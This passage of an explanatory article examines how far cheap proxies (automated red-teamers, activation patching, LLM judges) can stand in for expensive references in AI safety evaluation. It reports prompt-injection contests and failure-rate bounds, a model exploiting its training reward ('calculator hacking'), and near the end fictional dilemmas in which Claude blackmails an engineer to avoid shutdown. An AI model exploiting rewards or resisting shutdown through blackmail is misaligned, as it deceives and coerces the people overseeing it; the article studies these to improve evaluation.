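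Skill and persistence are harder to rule out. People who write a program are probably more capable and determined than those who don't. The way sessions were sorted also favours automation, because sessions with ten or fewer requests initially counted as manual, including those where people tried a few things and gave up. Language models helped classify the less obvious sessions, but they often disagreed. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o labelled 881.

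Mulla and colleagues also report many more attempts in automated sessions, an average of 472.5 compared with 8 in manual ones. The 472.5 cannot be the average for all 868 sessions they classified as automated, because those sessions would then contain 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole study. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 72 per automated session, still nine times as many as in a manual one. The study is good evidence that persistent attackers who use programs solve more challenges, but it cannot show how much of their success is due to the programs and how much to the persistence.

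When people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. This does not show that people are faster at the same task, since few would write a program for something they can solve by hand in two minutes.

The breakdown by challenge gives a little evidence about what each approach misses. Two of the 30 challenges were solved only with automation. Seven people solved another by hand and nobody solved it with automation, but only about two had tried to automate it.

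### Which attacks still need people

Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try. During GPT-Red's training, researchers or their software chose the task, the harmful goal and where to put the attack. The contest fixed the same things for people, so it did not test whether they could think of a new goal or a new place to put the attack.

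GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that take several turns of conversation, and attempts to obtain forbidden content such as help with weapons. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform in these areas, and OpenAI plans to continue using human and outside red-teamers alongside it.

Some failures are found only because a person notices something odd. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated attacker that learns from rewards needs a goal that a program or a judge can score, so it is poorly suited to finding a problem that nobody has defined. The paper also gives outside testers' knowledge of regional politics, culture, law and medicine as a reason to use them. A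 tester without that knowledge may not recognise a harmful answer.

Developers still pay for human attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its contest several times up to August 2026, and several leading AI companies are sponsoring a three-week public challenge with large prizes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's centre for AI standards, explains that developers do this because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets and defences.

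A more informative comparison would give both methods the same model and list the weaknesses each one found. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both had missed, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose an automated attacker finds 60 weaknesses and people find 30, with 20 in common. The automated attacker has found two thirds of the weaknesses that people found. If it has also found two thirds of all weaknesses, there are 90 in total. The two methods together found 70, so 20 remain undiscovered. The true number of undiscovered weaknesses is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one method to find is often hard for the other too.

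### Why a 0.05% failure rate is not a general bound

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the model's three versions, then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the chat. Other tests gave very different results. The table's first and last rows come from Wallace and colleagues. The figures for indirect injections, which arrive through outside material such as emails and web pages, come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

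| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol) | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's tests of indirect injections (all three versions) | 2.9–3.8% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The last row somewhat exaggerates the danger. It includes attacks that the researchers selected for their strength, and labelling errors and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some tests. Even so, the results differ by a factor of hundreds depending on where the attacks came from.

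A failure rate always belongs to a pair, the model and its attacker. If q is the share of an attacker's attempts that are of a given kind, and v is the model's chance of failing against that kind, then

failure rate = q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + …

Suppose there are two kinds of attack, and the model initially fails against half of each. The automated attacker uses the second kind once in 1,000 attempts. Training on its attacks makes the model fully resistant to the first kind but no more resistant to the second, because examples of the second are so rare. The automated attacker's success rate drops from 50% to 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05%. A person who uses only the second kind still succeeds half the time.

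Real training may well protect against kinds of attack that it did not include, and the held-out tests suggest that some of GPT-5.6's training did. But an attacker that learns by reward can settle on one narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues often saw this in early experiments with a single defending model, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

The 0% for human attacks is no better as a general bound, because people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, and replayed them on Claude Opus 4.5, none worked. Yet people who attacked Opus directly had broken it in about a third of the scenarios.

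### No success in 3,000 attempts

Failed attacks do give some statistical information. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no success:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no successes in 3,000 attempts can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%.

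The bound applies only to the attacker, the model and the mix of scenarios used in the test. It also requires independent attempts, which red-teaming rarely provides. If the 3,000 attempts are 100 nearly identical versions of each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to about 10%.

Attackers who learn from their failures violate the assumption in another way. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, the same model succeeded more often when it could refine its attack after each result than when it had to make separate attempts. A success rate from separate attempts can therefore understate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed.

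Even a valid bound of 0.1% may not be reassuring, because an attacker who succeeds at that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another 3,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that someone with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a developer would need about 58,000 independent attempts on a single model without a success. That is more than a fifth of all the attempts in Gray Swan's contest. An automated attacker could make them far more cheaply than people could, but the resulting bound would apply only to that attacker, not to experts.

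## How far can the expensive reference itself be trusted?

Expert attackers are a doubtful reference in red-teaming because an automated attacker may find more than they do. The other references also have problems. A patch can cause effects that never occur in normal use, and human raters often face questions with several reasonable answers. Many studies replace people with a stronger model, which may share the proxy's mistakes. A proxy can therefore agree with a reference because both have the same flaws.

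### Patches that create unnatural states

Activation patching can mislead even though it is repeatable, because it combines activations from two runs, and the combination may never occur on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose two numbers describe a model's state, and its normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the normal state (1, 0) and the second from another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The paper also reports similar departures from normal states in real models with three common techniques.

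A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, and Grant and colleagues stress that finding one does not invalidate a result. The danger is that a patch activates a pathway the model never normally uses and still produces the expected answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and

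output = 2h₂ + h₃

A small network has input x, hidden units h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and output 2h₂ + h₃. Without intervention, the output always equals x, and only h₃ contributes to it. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where it was 5. Replacing h₃ changes the output to 5. But researchers often patch a *direction*, a weighted combination of units. Patching the equal combination of h₁ and h₂ adds 2 to each, so the units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This result seems to show that the network stores its input in that direction, although h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero in normal use.

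*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a direction by training it to change the output in the intended way, so it can easily find directions like this one. Makelov and colleagues used it on GPT-2 Small to look for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first in a sentence. In one layer, replacing all the neuron activations slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name, but patching a single learned direction reduced that preference by 47%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, patching reduced the preference by only 14%.

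### How common are these artefacts?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling such results illusions. They pointed out that the test that removes part of the direction rejects even h₃ in the three-unit network, although h₃ is plainly the right answer. With the same inputs, removing that part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

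Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model normally gets 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that changed answers are the wrong measure, because several components usually share a signal, and one that halves the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The second experiment, on factual recall, was easier to criticise because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction may simply return the answer it was trained to give.

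The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which patches in a real model had worked for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching them off shows exactly which patches relied on them. The study covers 1.4 million interventions.

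DAS often used the planted pathways. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes came mostly through pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. For the choice between singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded in almost 90% of cases.

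On the pronoun task, measuring how far a patched activation was from normal ones did not reliably distinguish patches that worked through a planted pathway from genuine successes. The planted-pathway patch was farther from the nearest normal activation only 21% to 46% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patches using a distance measure that allows for correlations between activations. That measure did better in some settings, but its results ranged from 28% to 82%.

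Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream. It restricts each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time when individual neurons left their normal range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the rate fell to 39–70% in the three larger models.

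In the unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds, and none that replaced a whole activation. This suggests that the artefacts are rare, but the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual, so it would also miss most natural cases of that kind. The main exception to the low flag rates was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of that version's successful patches on verbs.

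Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found another reason to distrust learned directions. In six small models, patching a direction found by DAS changed the output significantly more than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. A part can have a larger effect than the whole because, for small changes,

effect of whole state ≈ effect of direction + effect of everything else

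If a direction has an effect of 3 and the rest of the state has an effect of −2, the whole state has an effect of 1. DAS is usually trained to produce the largest possible effect, so it favours directions like this. At the last state before the output, its directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the entire input. When the researchers trained it to match the true effect instead, changing nothing else, the result was typically within 3% of that effect. An unusually large effect is therefore weak evidence that a learned direction is the one the model uses.

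These results are more worrying for learned directions than for attribution patching, which is usually checked against replacing whole activations. The evidence on whole-activation replacement is reassuring so far, though the test may not detect every problem.

### What patching one component leaves open

Researchers who patch one component at a time miss interactions even if the patches stay within normal states, as with the two attention heads that could replace each other. Yet researchers who explain circuits often assume that a component's effect stays the same after another component changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examined one candidate interaction in each of 185 runs on three models. In 171 runs, patching both components together made the interaction more than ten times as visible (in mean square).

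They propose a direct test for two components, A and B, where A feeds into B:

change in B's effect = Y(both patched) − Y(A patched, B held) − Y(B patched) + Y(neither patched)

Y is the model's preference for the right answer, and "held" means that B keeps its original output instead of responding to the change in A. For example, suppose patching B lowers Y from 3.0 to 2.0 when A is unchanged, and from 1.5 to 0.7 after A has changed. The drops are 1.0 and 0.8, so the difference is 0.2.

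In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, the change was 2.6% of B's usual effect in the median run, though the largest change within a run was typically 17%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates, but its comparison with unrelated attention heads was inconclusive because most of their effects were too close to numerical noise. The test also fixes B's output, so it does not measure how A alters what B computes.

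Patching results also depend on which prompts and patches researchers average over. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a patching score as a sample estimate and calculates confidence intervals for it. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple worst-case formula requires 738 independent tests for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. This number is valid only if researchers fix it in advance. If they keep checking and stop when the result looks good, they need wider intervals. In GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

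### Questions with several reasonable answers

Part of the difficulty with human ratings comes from the question raters are asked. If the instructions are vague or some context is missing, a rater may find two labels equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that making raters choose one label then can lead a developer to select the wrong LLM judge.

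Suppose that 10 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably be called either. When people must pick one label, they call the 30 harmless. Judge A labels those 30 only as harmless, while judge B gives them both labels if allowed and otherwise picks "toxic". With one label per comment, judge A agrees with people on all 100 comments and judge B on only 70. If people and judges could give every reasonable label, judge B would agree with people on all 100 and judge A on 70. A website that wants to remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic should use judge B, but the forced labels favour judge A.

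Guerdan and colleagues compared eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks. On a set of online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices about toxicity, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed several labels, Mistral Small ranked first. Claude's consistency with human decisions about which comments to remove was 30% worse than Mistral Small's.

Nobody had asked the human raters for all the labels they found reasonable, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of rates based on the judges' own answers. If the true rate is below about 20%, one existing measure, which compares the full spread of people's forced choices with the judge's, works almost as well as the new one. The 30% therefore shows how serious the problem could be, but its usual size is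 unknown.

The simplest remedy is to tell raters how to handle unclear cases, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Otherwise, researchers can ask raters for every label they consider reasonable. If researchers already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset and estimate how one translates into the other. In the experiments, 100 of these pairs were enough to select judges almost as well as complete data did.

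### Agreement between people as a yardstick

The rate at which people agree with each other, the standard used for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, is a fairer target for a judge than 100% agreement. A judge that scores well below that rate is clearly a poor substitute for another rater, but a score above it is harder to interpret.

Suppose raters choose between two labels for each reply, and each rater has an independent 80% chance of choosing the label most people would. Two raters then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of replies. A judge that always chooses the majority label agrees with a single rater on 80% of replies, which exceeds the agreement between raters just because the judge is more consistent.

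Now suppose that the majority label is wrong for 10% of replies, perhaps because most people like being flattered. A second judge that is always right agrees with a rater on

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

of replies. Both judges exceed the human figure of 68%, but the one that shares people's bias has the higher score. Adding raters doesn't fix this. The majority of five raters would give the majority label for 94% of replies, so random errors nearly disappear, but the bias remains.

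The judge and the human also have to be scored against the same reference. The first judge would match the majority vote of three raters 90% of the time, and a fourth person would match it 74% of the time. Comparing the judge's 90% with the 68% agreement between two individuals would overstate the judge's advantage.

### When the reference is another model

Many of the expensive references in alignment research are themselves models, like the large reward model that Gao and colleagues used as their gold standard. A stronger model is probably more accurate than the proxy, but agreement between them is informative only if they tend to make different mistakes. For yes-or-no labels,

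agreement = 1 − proxy's error rate − reference's error rate + 2 × share of cases where both are wrong

If a proxy and its reference are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and they agree on 68%. If they are always wrong about the same cases, they agree on 100%, although the proxy is still only 80% accurate. If a developer then corrects half of the proxy's errors, its accuracy rises to 90%, but its agreement with the reference falls from 100% to 90%, so the proxy appears to have become worse.

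A proxy and its reference can share errors because two models learned from similar text, because one learned from the other's outputs, or because the proxy and reference rely on the same superficial evidence. Weon and Kang (2026) studied the third case in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*. One of their scores compares the first 50 characters of two models' replies to the same prompt to find prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. They validated the score against a label produced by searching the same 50 characters for refusal phrases.

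A pair of replies that the phrase search marked as different scored higher than an unmarked pair 98.5% of the time. When a judge model marked the pairs instead, after reading the complete replies, the figure was 59%, and guessing would give 50%. In 11 of the 13 pairs that the phrase search marked, the replies began differently but both went on to refuse. For example, when asked how to steal a car, one model began with "Here's a thinking process" and the other with "I cannot provide instructions".

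Weon and Kang ran a more controlled test with factual questions, using a proxy that checked whether the expected answer appeared in the text. They varied only how much text the score and proxy both used. With 50 characters, the score did no better than chance against judged correctness, but its result against the proxy was 18 percentage points higher. With 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 4.5 points.

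Overlap explained only part of the gap. When the researchers applied the proxy only to the text after the first 50 characters, a gap of 12 points remained, partly because a reply's opening helps to predict what comes later. Their reference was also a judge model's verdicts, and the refusal result did not hold up when they tested its sensitivity to errors in those verdicts. Of the 20 cases they audited, 13 were undecidable. Researchers should report which text each measurement uses and publish the full replies so that others can repeat the comparison on different parts.

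### When the proxy may be better than the reference

If the reference has errors, a disagreement between it and the proxy doesn't show which is wrong. Sometimes researchers can check an outcome that depends on neither, by observing the real effects of an attack, running a program's tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. But tests may be incomplete, and no similar check exists for whether a reply was flattering.

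Researchers can also set the true answer themselves, as in the earlier experiments with invented facts and hidden quirks. Weon and Kang checked their audit on artificial data, where they had set how much of the agreement came from shared text. Applying the proxy to the complete reply failed as a repair, leaving a gap of 0.25 when none of the agreement came from shared text and 0.27 when all of it did. Applying the proxy only to the remaining text worked better, with the gap falling from 0.16 to about −0.04.

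Researchers choose what to plant, which is the weakness of planted truth. Liu and Chen warn that three of their four kinds of pathway are, by design, visible to their detector, so high scores on those are not evidence that it would work on natural pathways. The fourth kind, where only the combination of neuron values is unusual, is more informative because it breaks the detector's main assumption.

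Where neither approach is possible, researchers can ask new experts to settle the disagreements without telling them which label came from the proxy. Suppose a judge and human raters label 1,000 replies and disagree about 100. If the experts side with the judge in 60 cases and the raters in 40, the judge is 2 percentage points more accurate overall, because the other 900 replies affect both equally. This is modest evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The experts need more time or information than the original raters had, or they may repeat the same mistakes. They should also be allowed to answer that both labels are reasonable.

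Estimating how accurate the judge and the raters are also requires checking replies on which they agree, because both can give the same wrong label. Suppose the experts also review a random 90 of the 900 replies on which the two agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones, and find that the shared label is wrong for nine. That implies about 90 shared errors among the 900. The judge is then about 87% accurate and the raters about 85%, even though they agree on 90% of replies.

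## When does agreement found in one setting hold in another?

Even with a trustworthy reference and precise measurement, a judge's measured error rates describe only the outputs in the validation set. *Transport* is the question of whether those rates also hold in the target setting, such as next month's conversations or a model that does not exist yet. If the target setting contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the developer can correct the error rates using its existing labels. But it needs new reference measurements if the judge starts to make different mistakes on the same kinds of cases.

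### When only the mix of cases changes

The chatbot company's judge wrongly flags 5% of non-sycophantic replies. Suppose this is an average of 3% for casual conversations, which make up 80% of the validation set, and 13% for conversations about health, which make up the other 20%. If half of next month's conversations are about health, the false-alarm rate will be

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 13% = 8%

The company can work this out without paying its raters again. In effect, it gives each labelled conversation a weight:

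weight = share of that type in the target setting / share of that type in the validation set

Health conversations get a weight of 2.5 and casual conversations get 0.625. The same weights correct any other average, such as the judge's hit rate.

Reweighting works under two conditions. Every type of conversation in the target setting must appear in the validation set, which the company can check by counting. The judge's error rates within each type must also be the same as before, which the company can't confirm from the old labels.

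Uneven weights also reduce the information a sample provides. Statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 500 labelled conversations provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones. If 98% of next month's conversations were about health, the effective sample size would be only 104, because almost all the information would come from the 100 health conversations.

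Darmon and colleagues considered three proxies at Meta: a scaled-up human review and two classifiers based on language models. Before reweighting, the human review agreed closely with the experts. After the reweighting that lowered the estimated share of scam accounts from 31.9% to 3.0%, the human review caught only 17% of scams, and the classifiers caught 32% and 30%. The proxies did well on the kind of account that fills the review queue and badly on the rest of the platform, so the team rejected all three.

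A common correction would not have solved the problem. It subtracts a proxy's average error on the labelled cases from the proxy's estimate for the whole population. This lowered the human-review estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted figure of 3.0%, because the correction assumes that the labelled accounts resemble accounts across the platform. The reweighted figure is also uncertain, because the weights varied so much that the effective sample size was too small. Darmon and colleagues treat it only as the best available estimate.

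### When the judge makes different mistakes

Suppose model A misbehaves in 4% of cases and model B in 2%. A judge catches 90% of the misbehaviour in both, but it wrongly flags 2% of A's good outputs and 5% of B's. It will report

A: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.5%

B: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

Model B scores worse than model A with the judge, although B misbehaves half as often. The judge is right about 97.7% of A's outputs and 94.9% of B's, so a validation study of either model would look reassuring. This can happen even when both models get the same prompts, because they write different kinds of answers and the judge makes different errors on them.

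Sometimes a developer can reduce this problem to a change of mix. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of good outputs written in a plain tone and 6% of those in a warm tone, whichever model wrote them. If 20% of A's good outputs are warm and 80% of B's are, the judge wrongly flags 2% of A's good outputs and 5% of B's, as in the example. A developer who records the tone of each output can then correct B's figure using labels from A alone. This works only if the recorded features explain the whole difference between the two error rates.

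### Testing the mean residual

There is a more general check that does not require knowing why the judge's errors changed. Let S be the judge's score, f(S) the reference value that the calibration rule predicts from it, and Y the actual reference value. Then, in any target setting,

average of Y − average of f(S) = average of (Y − f(S))

The right-hand side is the mean residual, so the calibrated estimate is unbiased exactly when the mean residual in the target setting is zero. This follows from the definition and holds without any assumptions about the judge.

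A developer who calibrated the judge on model A would learn that 65.2% of flagged outputs are misbehaviour, and 0.42% of unflagged ones. For model B, this rule predicts

0.067 × 65.2% + 0.933 × 0.42% = 4.8%

The true rate is 2%, so the mean residual is −2.8 percentage points. The developer cannot detect this from the judge's scores, however many there are, and has to obtain reference labels for a random sample of B's outputs and compare them with the predictions.

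The condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a judge rates long replies 10 points too high and short ones 10 points too low, the mean residual is zero when half the replies are long. The average score is then correct, but each individual score is still off by 10 points, and the average becomes too high if a new version of the model writes a larger share of long replies.

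*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) built an evaluation method around this test. Five *policies*, each a model with a particular prompt and settings, answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The first policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, at 16 times the price, supplied the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

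Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge on the first policy and tested the mean residual for each of the other four. Three passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated it by almost a third of the scale on average. It still ranked last, so the judge could identify the worst policy but not measure how bad it was. When a policy fails, they recommend recalibrating on its own outputs or not reporting a level for it.

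Without calibration, the judge's 95% confidence intervals did not contain the true average in any of 50 repetitions. These intervals accounted only for sampling error, which was about 0.005 with 1,000 outputs, while the raw averages were typically off by about 0.08. When the scores were calibrated and the intervals also accounted for uncertainty in the calibration, about 95% of them contained the true average. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy. Lack of calibration affected rankings much less. Raw scores put 91% of pairs of policies in the right order, and calibrated scores that also accounted for answer length put 94% in the right order.

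The experiment's main weakness is that its reference, GPT-5, came from the same company as the judge. The two may overrate the same answers, so a policy could pass the test even if people disliked its answers. The three policies that passed were also very similar to the first, since all were Llama models meant to give good answers. Their passing is therefore weak evidence that a calibration would carry over to a model from another developer.

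A bias as large as −0.31 is also easy to detect. Landesberg and Narayan suggest labelling 50 to 200 outputs per policy. In the example of models A and B, where the bias is smaller, the developer would usually miss it with 50 labels from B, detect it about 70% of the time with 200, and need about 250 to detect it 80% of the time. Passing the test therefore rules out large biases but not ones that could reverse the order of two good models, so an interval for the mean residual is more informative than a pass.

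A calibration learned on other models' outputs may fail when the judge assesses its own, so this case needs a separate check. When GPT-4o-mini judged programs it had written, with unit tests as the reference, the mean residual was −0.065.

### When the rate of misbehaviour changes

Stable error rates and a stable calibration are different things, and a change in the behaviour itself can preserve one and break the other. At the chatbot company, 24.6% of flagged replies and 0.43% of unflagged ones are sycophantic. Suppose the true rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay at 80% and 5%. The judge now flags 8% of replies, and the calibration predicts

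0.08 × 24.6% + 0.92 × 0.43% = 2.4%

so the company misses most of the increase. A flag has become more trustworthy, since 40% of flagged replies are now sycophantic, but the calibration still treats it as 24.6%. Working backwards from the error rates instead, as in the first section's formula, gives (8% − 5%) / 0.75 = 4%, the right answer.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern in another experiment, which used pairs of chatbot answers. Answer A won about 51% of the time in the test data, and they varied its win rate in the labelled data from 30% to 70%. The error of their calibration method ranged from −0.14 to +0.14, while the error of the method based on error rates stayed within ±0.007. But when the labelled and test data matched, calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the other method.

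Neither method is safe in general. The first assumes that a given score means the same thing as before, and the second assumes that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are unchanged. The second assumption is often more natural for a new model, because developers evaluate the model to learn whether the rate of bad outputs has changed. But it fails in the example of models A and B, where the judge's false-alarm rate differs between the two. Finding out which assumption holds requires labels for the new model's outputs.

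### Learning from many past settings

Another way to judge whether a relationship will hold is to see how often it has held before. One earlier success is weak evidence, since attribution patching, for example, worked well on one robot model and failed on another.

Darmon and colleagues organise their checks at Meta into four levels, which test whether the labelled cases represent the population, whether the proxy matches the reference case by case, whether it gives the same average or treatment effect, and whether the relationship is stable across past settings. Every candidate proxy failed in two of the six applications they describe, the scam estimate and one concerning the quality of advertisements. In the advertising case, the checks stopped the company from deploying a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

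A proxy can predict individual outcomes poorly and still be useful for estimating treatment effects. The model for customers' non-payment predicted individual outcomes poorly because payments over 60 days vary a great deal. But across 27 comparisons from the 22 experiments, its estimated treatment effects explained 82% of the variation in the true effects and had the correct sign in 23 cases. On average, a predicted effect of 1 corresponded to a true effect of 0.98. This relationship varied no more across experiments than chance would produce, but the measurements were noisy enough to hide moderate variation. The team considers such checks unreliable with fewer than five past settings.

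These checks treat the next setting as a draw from the same pool as the earlier ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) formalize that idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. They accept that no single proxy captures what people want, so they describe the goal through a population of proxies. Each proxy consists of a measure of loss, a distribution of cases and a maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. Each proxy has its own limit, so better imitation cannot compensate for too many collisions.

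Developers train on some of these proxies and test the finished system on new ones, drawn independently from the same population. One of the theorems says how many are enough. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the system passes n new proxies, each tested on k fresh cases. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the population can exceed its limit by more than γ if

n ≥ 2 log(1/δ) / ε and k ≥ log 2 / (2γ²)

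This requires 120 proxies with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases in total, for 95% confidence, a share of 5% and a margin of 0.1. The result holds for any system, however complicated, as long as developers finalize it before the test. If they revise the system after a failure, they need new proxies. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also consider how many new proxies are needed to estimate the gap between the system's average performance on the training proxies and on the whole population. The number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

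The mathematics is sound, but the assumption that requirements are drawn from a population is hard to satisfy. People or AI systems write a list of requirements, and a requirement that nobody thinks of has no chance of being drawn. Independence is as doubtful here as it is for red-teaming attempts. If the 120 proxies were near-copies of 10 ideas, the formula would guarantee only that at most about 60% of the population exceeds its limit. The population also determines how much each requirement counts, and the 5% that the theorem allows to exceed the limit could include a requirement whose violation would be catastrophic.

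Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge most of these problems and leave open how to build a population that represents human intentions. Their framework is most useful for requirements that already come in large numbers, such as the clauses of a detailed policy. It gives a good reason to hold out whole kinds of test, not just individual examples. It cannot show that a more capable future model will behave as well when it faces requirements outside the population.

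### Forecasting a new model's behaviour

Developers rarely check whether measurements made before a release predict what happens afterwards. OpenAI has done so for several models in its GPT-5 series. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real traffic.

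The main comparison was with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which are also real but were selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most.

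The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This removed differences in what users asked, but most of the largest errors remained. They came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, for instance in how tools responded. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A sample with the right mix of conversations can therefore still give badly wrong rates if the test conditions differ from those in deployment.

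Because the same grader produced both sides of the comparison, the study tests whether measured rates carry over, not whether the measurements are right. It also covers only single replies, while newer models may work alone on a task for hours. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it observed. The company reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, and advises matching tests to real tasks in length as well as content.

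### Training on the test

A test can also become less informative because developers train a model to pass it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. They wanted this rate to reflect a much broader tendency to misbehave, which they measured separately with automated audits.

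Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI declined to misbehave lowered its misbehaviour rate on the original test only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%. But the separate audits showed no corresponding reduction in misbehaviour.

Another dataset consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. With about one twenty-eighth as much text, it improved the test result by the same amount and also improved the audit results. Two versions of the model could therefore have nearly the same test score but differ in their general behaviour, which violates Prentice's criterion.

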